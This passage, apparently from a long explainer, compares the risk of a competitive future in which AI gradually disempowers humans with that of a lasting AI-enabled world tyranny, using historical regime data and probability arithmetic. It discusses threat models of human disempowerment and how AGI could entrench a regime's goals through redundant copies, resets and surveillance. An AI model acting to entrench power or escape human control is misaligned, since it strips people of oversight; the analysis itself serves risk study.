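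Culture similarly depends on people. Ideas compete for followers, and an idea that destroys its followers usually disappears with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, dwindled from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. If AI systems wrote, spread and consumed much of the world's culture, a harmful idea could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, and companies trained later models on text that included them. A few lines of instructions can now make unrelated AI systems imitate Sydney. The character did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

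Governments would also have less reason to listen to citizens they no longer needed, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but this could make the political problem worse, because they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

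The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might start with all the income and see it double while the economy grows a hundredfold, leaving them with 2 per cent of the total. They may live better than before, but they have little influence over what happens next. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford basic necessities.

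Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a related outcome that he considers extreme and unlikely. He adds that competition with AI could make people less capable, because they would put less effort into learning and have fewer skilled adults to imitate. Machines would then overtake people sooner than one would expect from comparing them with today's workers. In his account, the people who suffer lose out to a small human elite.

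The main criticism of the gradual disempowerment argument also concerns who would own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, points out that wages are not the only form of income. If people own all the AI systems, everything the systems earn goes to people. Even if AI systems earned wages themselves, governments could tax them heavily. Wiblin raised the question of ownership in an interview about the paper. The objection is a good one, but it shows only that owners would be protected. Markets respond to people's wishes in proportion to their money, so someone with no shares and no job would have to rely on charity or the state.

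The same response gives reasons to doubt that even the owners would lose control. Only a few dozen people might run the leading countries and AI companies. With honest AI advice, they would know that disaster was coming, and a group that small should be able to agree to prevent it. The response includes a guess that all humans losing power while AI does what its designers intend is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

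One of the paper's authors answered a similar point in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to make an unbreakable threat. A state with a weaker diplomat might also refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick. He was unsure which would happen and said it depended on whether collective action problems become easier or harder when everybody gets smarter together.

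*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the strongest version of the argument it criticises. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies, people who let their AI systems pursue some goals of their own might gain an advantage over people who did not. To feel good about this, they might come to believe that AI systems deserve a share of the world, or that the distant future does not matter, and so give up their property willingly. Those who disagreed would use AI less and own a shrinking part of the economy.

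The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but hardly any that slows it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank will soon fail can cause a run that ruins it, and the belief that AI will soon make workers powerless could likewise cause strikes, bans or serious conflict long before it came true.

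This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the resistance might still fail, and Jedlička himself thinks the future could go in several directions. Workers can strike effectively only while employers still need them. If wages rise before they collapse, many people may see no reason to resist until it is too late.

If the critics are right about ownership, automation is more likely to lead to rule by a few people than to a world that nobody controls. Gradual disempowerment would then be weaker evidence for a competitive dystopia and stronger evidence for tyranny, whether under one government or many.

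### Life in a competitive world

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to describe life in a highly competitive society. It assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", arrive before other forms of AI that can do most human work. Employers copy the best workers as often as they like, so most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. Ems work most of the time for wages near subsistence. Many are short-lived copies that an em makes of itself to do a single task, after which they end or retire to a slower life.

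A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but an em that lived through it would experience a thousand years or more. Ordinary humans can no longer compete for jobs, so they live on their investments.

Hanson expects most ems to find their lives worth living. They need not suffer hunger or disease, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. They have friends, fall in love and take pride in their work. Our ancestors might have found our lives as strange and unpleasant as we may find the lives of ems. Hanson presents *The Age of Em* as a forecast rather than a recommendation.

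The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious at all. He also argued that employers would copy the most docile workers, which would make the em economy more like slavery than Hanson suggests. If ems are conscious and docile, the main question is whether a slave who has no wish to rebel can have a good life. If they are not conscious, they neither suffer nor enjoy anything, and the value of the em economy depends on the humans who live off it.

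In his 2016 review of the book, Alexander worried about what would come after the ems. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company could save money by replacing the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software. Eventually its customers might be other automated companies that need batteries for their lorries. Such an economy could build mines, factories and even spaceships without benefiting anyone.

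Hanson and Alexander differ mainly on how far competition can reshape a mind. Hanson thinks the brain is so tangled that for a long time engineers could make only small changes to ems, so ems would stay recognisably human. That is plausible for the short period he describes. Alexander worries about the longer run, when engineers have had time to learn how minds work or to replace ems with something cheaper.

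Carlsmith considers whether even a world of locusts would be as empty as people assume. Locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and defend themselves from one another, so they would probably need to be highly intelligent. Bostrom's second scenario left open whether such minds would be conscious. Carlsmith thinks it possible that any mind able to understand itself and its surroundings is conscious.

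Other good things might survive if they were useful. Rivals of equal strength often gain by cooperating, so a competitive world could contain trade, trust and perhaps friendship. Carlsmith is less hopeful about kindness to the weak, who have nothing to offer in return. He also doubts that useful things are always beautiful, and gives missiles as an example. Constant competition might produce great variety, as it does among plants and animals. Carlsmith suggests that people would feel about such a world much as they feel about nature, which some love for its richness and others find appalling because it contains so much suffering.

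These doubts make it harder to call every competitive future worthless, but they offer little reassurance. A useful trait and a trait we value might have gone together throughout human history only because our brains happened to combine them, and engineers might later separate them. Carlsmith concludes that completely unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that nobody should just let it happen.

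### The danger of preventing it

Stopping locusts could be frightening in its own right. If agreement cannot stop them, someone has to keep them from coming into existence or growing too powerful. Carlsmith's examples of possible measures include banning the creation of certain kinds of minds and limiting reproduction, space settlement, technological progress and military power. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him.

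A world authority's measures against competition might not work, because its own departments and AI systems could still compete for budgets and influence. Those best at gaining influence might gradually change the authority's goals. If the authority suppressed all internal rivalry, it might lose the ability to notice and correct its own mistakes.

People who favour strict control also tend to imagine the version they would like best, but they might get a totalitarian one. Even a milder version might act like an old guild that protected its members by keeping out anyone with a better idea. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against beings like locusts.

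An audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they regulate markets. Carlsmith largely agreed, and said the answer might be the rather boring one that the world needs the right mixture of freedom and control. But a country that regulates its markets badly can still learn from its rivals, whereas a ban on locusts would have to apply everywhere, because a single group that escaped it could outgrow everyone else.

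The worse the competitive world would be, the more of this danger is worth accepting. Suppose a well-governed world with restraints on competition is worth 80 points, a world of unrestrained competition is worth 20, and a world tyranny is worth nothing. If those are the only possibilities, the restraints are worth trying as long as the chance that they lead to tyranny is below 75 per cent. If the competitive world kept enough consciousness, friendship and variety to be worth 60, that limit would fall to 25 per cent.

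## Whether a world tyranny could last

The harm a world tyranny did would depend largely on how long it lasted. Most of the worst regimes of the past century fell within a lifetime. Anyone who expects a world tyranny to last longer has to explain what ended those regimes and why the same causes would not end a world tyranny.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

Bryan Caplan's explanation, in his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is about totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life. Ordinary dictatorships, which mainly demand political obedience, have often lasted much longer.

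Hitler's rule lasted twelve years and ended only because foreign armies destroyed it. Caplan notes that Hitler had no serious opponents inside Germany once he was dictator, and that his generals wanted a more cautious foreign policy. With fewer wars, he could probably have ruled until he died. (A group of officers did try to kill him in 1944, but by then Germany was losing.)

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and allowed some criticism of Stalin. The leaders who removed him in 1964 stopped the criticism but did not bring back mass killing. By 1985 the party had few reliable veterans of Stalin's time left, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had in practice returned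 farming to private hands and let people live fairly normal lives.

Caplan argues that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, not because it worked badly. He points out that the regimes were most secure when conditions were worst, since Stalin and Mao kept power while millions starved and reform came in better times. A more careful party could have guarded against reform by considering only hard-liners for the top job and killing men like Deng.

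He thinks leaders lost faith mainly because they could compare their countries with freer ones. People in the West were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be able to remove it at little risk. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned most foreign contact in the 1630s and kept the peace at home for over two centuries. But in 1853 American warships arrived, which Japan was too weak to fight, and the shogunate fell fifteen years later.

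A world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stop inventing things without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation would make the regime safer, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten it. A few totalitarian states that shared the world, as in Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, could also be stable, since none would make the others look bad. They would be in danger if one broke up and a piece of it became free.

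The argument relies on very few cases. Caplan admits that the collapses of the Soviet-bloc regimes were so interconnected that they count as roughly one case, and he put the chance of a world totalitarian government that lasted a thousand years at only 5 per cent. He may also overstate the influence of foreign examples. Stalin had killed many of his own colleagues, and those who outlived him had good reason to stop the killing even if they had never heard of the West, as officials in a world tyranny would.

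A tyranny can become milder and still be a tyranny. China became far less brutal after 1976, yet its people still cannot vote the Communist Party out. A world government could likewise become less brutal without giving up its hold on power.

### Choosing loyal successors

If succession is the weak point, the most dangerous technologies are those that keep reformers from inheriting power. Caplan's examples include brain scans to detect officials who secretly doubt the party, drugs that make people docile without making them much less productive, and genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of office. A more ambitious regime could breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. It could also extend the ruler's life. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if doctors could have kept them in perfect health.

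Chinese history gives an idea of how often the problem would arise. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. The average reign was therefore about 14 years, and at that rate a thousand years would need about 70 rulers. The table shows the chance that a regime survives that many successions, for different hypothetical risks that each new ruler dismantles it.

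| Chance that a new ruler ends the system | Regime survives 1,000 years | Regime survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24% | Less than one in a million |
| 0.1% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Screening would have to be extremely good to preserve a regime for ten thousand years. Longer lives would reduce the number of successions, though perhaps by less than Caplan expects, because a ruler who never aged could still be murdered or overthrown. An emperor's risk of losing the throne did not rise the longer he held it, as it should have if old age had ended most reigns.

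Caplan points out that some of these technologies might make tyranny less violent, because a government would not need terror to control people who already wanted to obey. It is harder to say whether such a government would rule against its subjects' interests, since it would have designed them to want whatever it did.

### Preserving a ruler's goals in software

AI could remove the need for successors. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions based on AGI could preserve a complicated set of goals, good or bad, and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

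A written constitution is a poor way to preserve goals, because people can come to interpret the same words differently. American judges still argue about what the framers intended in 1787. A regime with AGI could also store a mind, such as an emulation of its founder or an AI that understood the founder's wishes in detail. Officials who were unsure what the founder would have wanted could run a copy and ask it.

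Software is easy to preserve because computers can compare copies and correct any that differ. Suppose a regime keeps copies of the founder's mind in several places, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in any year. At the end of each year, a machine restores every copy to the version that most share. The regime loses the original only if most of the copies are damaged in the same year.

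| Number of copies | Average time until the original is lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years |
| 9 | 80 million years |

Even without damage, an AI system that runs for centuries may change its goals as it learns. The regime could limit this by regularly resetting its AI systems to their original state and telling them what had happened since. Freshly started copies could also review important decisions and stop any system whose goals had begun to change. If such systems also ran the army and the police, the regime would not need loyal humans.

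Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, little besides a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could end it. They do not predict that anyone will do this.

The most serious doubt is whether developers could give an AGI the goals they intended. Error correction would preserve any mistake in those goals. The table is based on the assumption that copies fail independently, but a flaw in the founder's design would be in all nine, and they might all act on it at once.

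It is also unclear whether a mind's goals are separate from the rest of its thinking. If an AGI kept its goals in a separate file, the regime could lock that file and let everything else improve. But whatever goals today's AI systems have are mixed in with their knowledge in the same networks of numbers, so changing what they know might also change what they pursue.

Even a perfectly preserved mind would meet situations nobody had foreseen. If a regime's machines must obey its founder, and two emulations of him disagree after his death, the original instruction does not settle which to obey. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention the extreme remedy of preventing all reasoning that might change the system's values, which would halt progress in philosophy. But new technologies often raise philosophical questions, such as whether a copy of a person is the same person, so the regime might have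 to halt technological progress as well.

On Caplan's argument, a world government could tolerate that because it would have no rivals to keep up with. But it would be less able to cope with a new disease, an asteroid or an alien civilisation. Caplan also observes that totalitarian regimes are bad at anticipating disasters, because officials who report bad news look disloyal. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI advisers could correct this weakness if the ruler allowed them to be honest.

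### Decay without rivals

Robin Hanson thinks that a lack of rivals could cause a government to decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he compares systems that keep improving with systems that deteriorate. Life on Earth as a whole keeps accumulating innovations, but individual organisms grow old and die. Industries with many different firms keep innovating, while those with very few innovate much less. Large computer programs become harder to change as programmers add features, because once-separate parts come to depend on one another. Eventually somebody replaces the program with a new one. Laws become tangled in much the same way.

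When an old company decays, a younger one can take its customers. A world government would have no competitor to replace it, so decay might leave everyone poorer without ending its rule. Caplan expects this kind of stagnation to make a world tyranny more secure.

Hanson concedes that a company's risk of dying does not seem to depend on its age, although older companies grow more slowly. *The mortality of companies*, the study he cites, gives two reasons why one might have expected the risk to rise with age. Older companies may accumulate rules and habits that make change difficult, and they may adapt so closely to one set of conditions that they cannot cope with another. A world government could protect itself from changing conditions by suppressing invention, but it would still accumulate rules.

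A world government could simplify its laws from time to time, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. It could also let provinces try different policies and copy the ones that worked. One reader of Hanson's post suggested that a successful world government would deal only with planetary threats and human rights and leave almost everything else to others. That might suit a democratic federation, but it would be dangerous for a tyrant, because a province free enough to show that life could be better might also become a rival.

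Hanson has also worried that a world government might choose to destroy civilisation. He compares this to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if that mood is suicidal. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a month, the person has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 months, or about 83 years. If there were many independent countries, the others might survive a collective madness in one of them.

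The comparison probably exaggerates the danger. Large governments usually change their minds more slowly than individuals, and many constitutions delay drastic decisions. If only one such mood in a hundred lasted long enough for the government to act on it, the chance of surviving 1,000 months would rise to 99 per cent. But a dictator might be able to ignore the delays, so they would offer the least protection under a tyranny.

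Hanson did not find these worries urgent until he imagined a world government made competent by futarchy. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a large futarchy might get us to the stars if its long-term goal ruled out the collapse of civilisation. If its goal were bad, such as the self-preservation he fears, its competence would be dangerous because it would make the government more likely to last.

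### Whether old states are more likely to fall

If governments decay, they should become more likely to fall as they get older. *Demographics of co-ageing complex systems* defines ageing as a rise in the risk of failure over time. A jet engine ages in this sense, but a radioactive nucleus does not, because its risk stays the same. According to one theory, anything made of many interdependent parts tends to age, since the failure of one part damages the parts that rely on it.

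Arbesman (2011) studied the lifetimes of 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that they fitted the same kind of curve as radioactive decay. The average empire lasted about 220 years. On this curve, an empire has about a 37 per cent chance of ending in the next century, whether it is new or 500 years old.

*The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), by Scheffer and colleagues, found a different pattern in hundreds of premodern states. Resilience reports that in both databases they used, a state's risk of ending rose for the first two centuries and then stayed high. The table compares Arbesman's constant risk with an invented example of rising risk.

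| | Constant risk | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of ending in the first century** | 37% | 15% |
| **Chance of ending in the second century** | 37% | 30% |
| **Chance of ending in each later century** | 37% | 45% |
| **Chance of lasting 1,000 years** | 1% | 0.5% |

The studies may disagree because their samples differ in size. Two more flexible curves fitted Arbesman's data better than the one he chose for its simplicity, and his sample of 41 empires is too small to reveal a modest rise in risk. The larger study therefore deserves more weight.

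Under either pattern, few states last a thousand years, but the likely causes differ. We would expect a constant risk if most states ended through sudden shocks, such as invasions. A rising risk suggests that states gradually weaken from within, and Scheffer and colleagues mention growing inequality, environmental damage and institutions that enrich a few people as possible reasons. A world government would be safe from foreign invasion, but it could still weaken in these ways.

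*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of states in Europe, Asia and Africa. In the model, about 30 per cent of states collapse from within, because the number of people who expect elite positions outgrows the number of positions. Growing neighbours annex the rest. If the same proportions held for Arbesman's empires, removing the neighbours would raise the average lifetime from 220 years to about 730.

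Even that may overstate how long a world state would last. The largest empires in the model have few rivals capable of invading them, yet they do not last correspondingly longer, and all of them collapse from within. However, the model represents farming societies with ambitious human elites. A government run by AI systems might have no such elite, so the model is a better guide to a world empire that has one than to the regime that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

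### How long modern dictatorships last

Most modern dictatorships have been much shorter-lived than ancient empires. In 1999 the political scientist Barbara Geddes compared dictatorships that had ended since 1946. Military regimes had lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. These averages leave out regimes still in power, so they understate how long dictatorships last. Communists ruled Russia for 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

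The risk that a political system will fall also does not follow one pattern. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found that in some countries the risk of a change of system was high at first, then steady for a time, and then rose again. Other countries showed different patterns.

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) gives better evidence about what causes dictators to fall. He counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own regimes removed 68 per cent of them in coups, popular uprisings removed 11 per cent, and foreign intervention removed 5 per cent.

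These figures support Caplan's view that the main danger to a dictator comes from people close to him. They also suggest that a world dictator would not be much safer just because no foreign army could attack him. But foreign countries also matter in less direct ways. They can offer plotters money and refuge, and their example may persuade an official that the system should change.

Studies of how long states and regimes survive understate how long tyranny can last, because a coup often just replaces one dictator with another. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in 2014 that about half of the autocratic regimes that had fallen since 1946 gave way to another autocracy. If the same were true under a world government, and each dictatorship lasted 730 years on average, each unbroken period of dictatorship would last about 1,460 years on average. China had emperors for more than 2,000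 years even though its dynasties kept falling.

### Surveillance and protest

Caplan doubted that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian regimes last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without watching everyone. Cameras would also do little to reveal the private doubts of an apparently loyal official.

The best recent evidence comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared reports of local unrest with records of almost three million government contracts, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. This made it hard to tell whether the technology worked, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest.

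Beraja and colleagues solved this problem by using the weather. People are more likely to protest on fine days, and police purchases of cameras do not affect the weather. If facial recognition discourages protest, fine weather should cause less additional unrest in places that have already bought more of the technology, and the researchers found this pattern.

This is good evidence that the technology suppresses protest, but not that it keeps regimes in power. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite the cameras. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, but it was never close to losing power. On Svolik's figures, mass protest is a much smaller threat to dictators than their own colleagues.

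AI surveillance could be more useful against those colleagues. A coup requires officers and ministers to communicate, and software could read every message they sent. The people who ran the software would then be in the best position to plot, since they could hide their own messages. To avoid relying on them, a ruler would have to trust an AI to do the watching, so surveillance would protect him from insiders only if the AI was reliably loyal.

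### Settlements beyond the government's reach

A government that ruled the whole Earth would lose its monopoly if people settled beyond Earth, outside its control. Its subjects would have somewhere to flee and a different society to compare with their own. The settlers might eventually become strong enough to attack it.

A world tyranny could control a settlement on Mars fairly easily. Radio messages take 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, and the settlers would probably depend on supplies from Earth for a long time. Settlements around other stars would be much harder to control. News of a rebellion at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would take just over four years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to get there. If the rebels doubled their industry every ten years, it would be about 25 times as large when the fleet arrived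 as when the rebellion began.

A tyranny could avoid this problem by forbidding anyone to leave, as Hanson fears. But it would have to stop every attempt. Even if the chance of a successful escape were just one in 100,000 each year, an escape would be almost certain within a million years. A government confined to the Earth would also remain vulnerable to any disaster that could destroy the planet.

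A world government could instead settle space using AI systems that pursued its founder's goals without orders from home. But if the AI at even one star in a million became disloyal, a government that settled 100 billion stars would lose control of about 100,000 of them. Loyal AI systems nearby would try to crush each rebellion while it was still weak. If a single star system could hold out against them, the galaxy would again have many independent powers, and they would have to compete.

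## How to compare the probabilities

Either outcome could turn into the other, since a world tyranny may break up and competing states may unite under a tyrant. Comparing them therefore requires estimating how likely each is to arise and how long it would last. The arithmetic is simple and the inputs are mostly guesses, but writing them down shows which guess a disagreement depends on.

### A minimum for competition

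Assadi combines his three conditions for stopping competition in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither of the other two)

Suppose a forecaster gives a world government a 50 per cent chance of forming. If none forms, she gives the powers a 60 per cent chance of failing to coordinate. If they fail, she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that defence will not have a strong advantage either. Her minimum for an evolutionary future is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. If she expects half of such futures to be bad, her minimum for a competitive dystopia is 0.09. (All these inputs are invented.)

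The result is a minimum because a world government, for example, might let competition continue. But the formula assumes that competition will certainly decide the future if all three conditions fail. A forecaster who gave that only a 50 per cent chance would have to halve both results, to 0.09 and 0.045.

The "if" in the formula means that the danger from competition should be estimated only across futures without a world government. Suppose defence turns out to be strong in 50 of 100 possible futures. A world government forms in 10 of those 50, because conquest is hard, and in 40 of the other 50. That leaves 50 futures without a world government, and defence is strong in 40 of them. The chance that defence is weak is therefore 50 per cent overall but only 20 per cent if no world government forms. Strong defences both keep the world divided and protect people from competition, so a forecaster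 who used the overall figure would make competition look two and a half times as dangerous as it is.

The formula also shows how confident someone must be to dismiss an evolutionary future. If the three factors are equal, each must be below about 0.22 to bring the minimum under 1 per cent, so each condition needs at least a 78 per cent chance of holding even if the ones before it have failed. That takes confidence, though perhaps less than Assadi's wording suggests.

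Humanity might also die out, or lose control to AI, before competition has run its course. To allow for this, the forecaster multiplies her result by 1 − P(extinction). Published estimates of extinction risk vary widely. In Aird's (2020) database, the median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median among users of the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019 was 1 per cent. These estimates would reduce her result of 0.18 to about 0.15 and 0.178 respectively, so the adjustment matters less than most of the other inputs.

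The adjustment requires an estimate of the risk of extinction alone. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century covers all existential catastrophes, including permanent dystopias, so using it here would exclude some of the futures the forecaster is trying to count.

### The same calculation for tyranny

For a lasting world tyranny, a world government must form, it must be tyrannical, and the tyranny must last. If the forecaster gives these chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, their product is 0.045, half her figure of 0.09 for a competitive dystopia. If she raises the last two chances to 0.6 each, the product is 0.18, twice the figure for a competitive dystopia, so the ranking reverses even though that figure hasn't changed. The two outcomes are equally likely when the last two chances are each about 0.42.

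Raising the probability that a world government forms raises the probability of a tyrannical one and lowers the probability of a competitive dystopia. The table varies the first probability and keeps the forecaster's other assumptions about competition the same.

| Chance that a world government forms | Competitive dystopia (minimum) | Lasting tyranny, with 0.3 and 0.3 | Lasting tyranny, with 0.6 and 0.6 |
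|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 9% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 80% | 4% | 7% | 29% |

With these inputs, competitive dystopia is likelier in both cases if the chance of a world government is below one in three, and tyranny is likelier in both if that chance is above two in three. In between, which is likelier depends on how a world government would behave and how long it would survive.

The comparison slightly understates the chance of competitive dystopia, because its figure is a minimum and the figure for tyranny is an ordinary estimate. If a world government has a 50 per cent chance of forming and would then have a one in five chance of letting competition continue, and half of the resulting futures are bad, that adds 5 percentage points to the 9 per cent in the middle row. The total would still be below the harsher estimate for tyranny, but by much less.

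The estimate of how likely a tyranny is to last must also be based on tyrannies, not on world governments in general. Suppose half of all possible world governments form by conquest and half by consent. Those formed by conquest have a 0.8 chance of being tyrannical, and the tyrannical ones have a 0.8 chance of lasting. For those formed by consent, both chances are 0.2. Averaging each chance across the two groups gives 0.5 and 0.5, whose product is 0.25. But the correct chance of a lasting tyranny is 0.34, the average of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) and 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). Multiplying the averages understates the danger because the governments most likely to be tyrannical are also the most likely to last.

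Extinction cancels out of the comparison only if it is equally likely in a divided world and a united one. If rival powers have a 30 per cent chance of destroying humanity first and a world government has a 10 per cent chance, the forecaster's figures fall from 9 to 6.3 per cent for competitive dystopia and from 4.5 to about 4 per cent for tyranny. The figure for competitive dystopia falls by a larger proportion because a divided world is more likely to end in extinction instead.

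### Adding time

Both calculations treat the future as if it happened once. Over a long enough period, the world could unite and break up many times. The simple model of a government that switches between democracy and dictatorship also works for a world that switches between division and unity. If u is the chance per century that a divided world unites and b is the chance that a united world breaks up, then in the long run

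share of time united = u / (u + b)

The table starts with a divided world and sets u at 1 per cent a century, so a divided period lasts 10,000 years on average.

| Chance per century that a united world breaks up | Average length of a united period | Long-run share of time united | Chance of being united 1,000 years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 years | 17% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 91% | 10% |
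| 0 | For ever | 100% | 10% |

The difference between these worlds would barely affect a forecast for the next thousand years, but it would almost entirely determine one for the next million. In the bottom row, the world stays divided for longer, on average, than all of recorded history, yet a single state still wins in the end, so how long each outcome lasts can matter more than which comes first.

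A world government need not be tyrannical. If three in ten world governments are tyrannical when they form and all last equally long, the world is under tyranny for 30 per cent of the time it is united. If tyrannies last ten times as long as other world governments, the share rises to 81 per cent. If non-tyrannical governments last ten times as long as tyrannies, as they might if Wendt is right that people never stop struggling for recognition, it falls to 4 per cent. The comparison therefore depends more on the evidence about what would keep a world tyranny in power than on the chance that any one world government is tyrannical.

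Division could become permanent too. *Are competing nation states already in lock-in?*, a forum post, sets out a case that it already has, because countries constantly compete for resources and power, though the author does not necessarily endorse the argument. The isolation of distant galaxies could eventually have the same effect. If both a world state and division can be permanent, whichever becomes permanent first will last, so timing matters a great deal. Suppose each century brings a 0.1 per cent chance of a permanent world state and a 0.3 per cent chance of permanent division. Division then comes first three times out of four. But permanent division need not be a dystopia, since communities that cannot reach one another cannot compete.

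The model is only an illustration, and its weakest assumption is that the chances never change. New weapons or AI could make unification much more likely in the next century than in the past fifty centuries. Settling other stars could later make it almost impossible. The model also treats every divided period alike, although people after a million years of competition may want different things from people today.

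Comparing the outcomes by how many years each lasts ignores how many people live under them. If all inhabited planets have equal populations, a civilisation with a million of them contains as many people over 1,000 years as a single planet does over a billion. A very long tyranny on Earth could therefore matter less than a short period that determined who settled the galaxy.

### Published estimates

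Several people have estimated the probabilities of related events, and their definitions of those events matter as much as the numbers. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives its own estimate and quotes Caplan's in full. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses the figures in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Metaculus has a forecasting question, *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?*, and *David Althaus's Shortform* gives a looser guess.

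| Source | What has to happen | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | Emerges in the next 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Someone gains a decisive advantage over rivals and entrenches a totalitarian regime for many millennia or for ever | Roughly the next century | 0.3% |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a non-trivial part of the universe and causes astronomical suffering indefinitely | None given | Perhaps more than 1% |
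| Ord | Dystopias, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets or radical experiments destroy humanity's long-term potential | The next 100 years | About 2% |
| Metaculus | One government governs 80% of the Earth's population and economy | By 2100 | 6% |
| Bostrom | Life from Earth forms a singleton of any kind | None given | More likely than not |

The Metaculus figure dates from December 2024, when 145 people had made forecasts. By September 2025, Metaculus showed 7 per cent. Bostrom's answer is far higher, but the two are compatible because he set no deadline and his singleton need not be a government. Neither estimate is about tyranny. A democratic federation that included most of the world would meet Metaculus's criteria even if it broke up the following year.

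Ord's 2 per cent covers both outcomes, along with nanotechnology and aliens, so it can't be used to compare them. He divides permanent dystopias into three types, according to whether the people living in them want them. A world tyranny is an "enforced" dystopia, while a competitive dystopia resembles the kind he calls "undesired". He gives a separate 10 per cent to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. It is unclear whether this includes a gradual handover of power to AI systems under competitive pressure.

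Ord's standard for a dystopia also differs from Caplan's. An older version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes him as saying that a dystopia must lock off almost all of humanity's potential to be an existential catastrophe, but need not last for millions of years. If civilisation could still flourish afterwards, Ord calls the period a "dark age". A tyranny that lasted 1,500 years and gave way to a free and prosperous world would therefore meet Caplan's standard but not Ord's.

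The same older version shows how easily these definitions can be confused. It describes Caplan's 5 per cent as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, then argues that the true risk is much lower because most long-lasting regimes would not be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate requires a regime to last only a thousand years.

Estimates can also look further apart than they are because they cover different periods. Caplan's 5 per cent chance of tyranny over a thousand years looks about sixteen times as large as the 80,000 Hours figure. If the chance of it emerging were the same in every century, Caplan's estimate would be about 0.5 per cent a century, which is less than twice that figure. The estimates still differ in what they measure, because 80,000 Hours counts only regimes that last much longer. Spreading the risk evenly is also probably wrong, since 80,000 Hours expects AI to make the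 coming century unusual.

### What the estimates are made of

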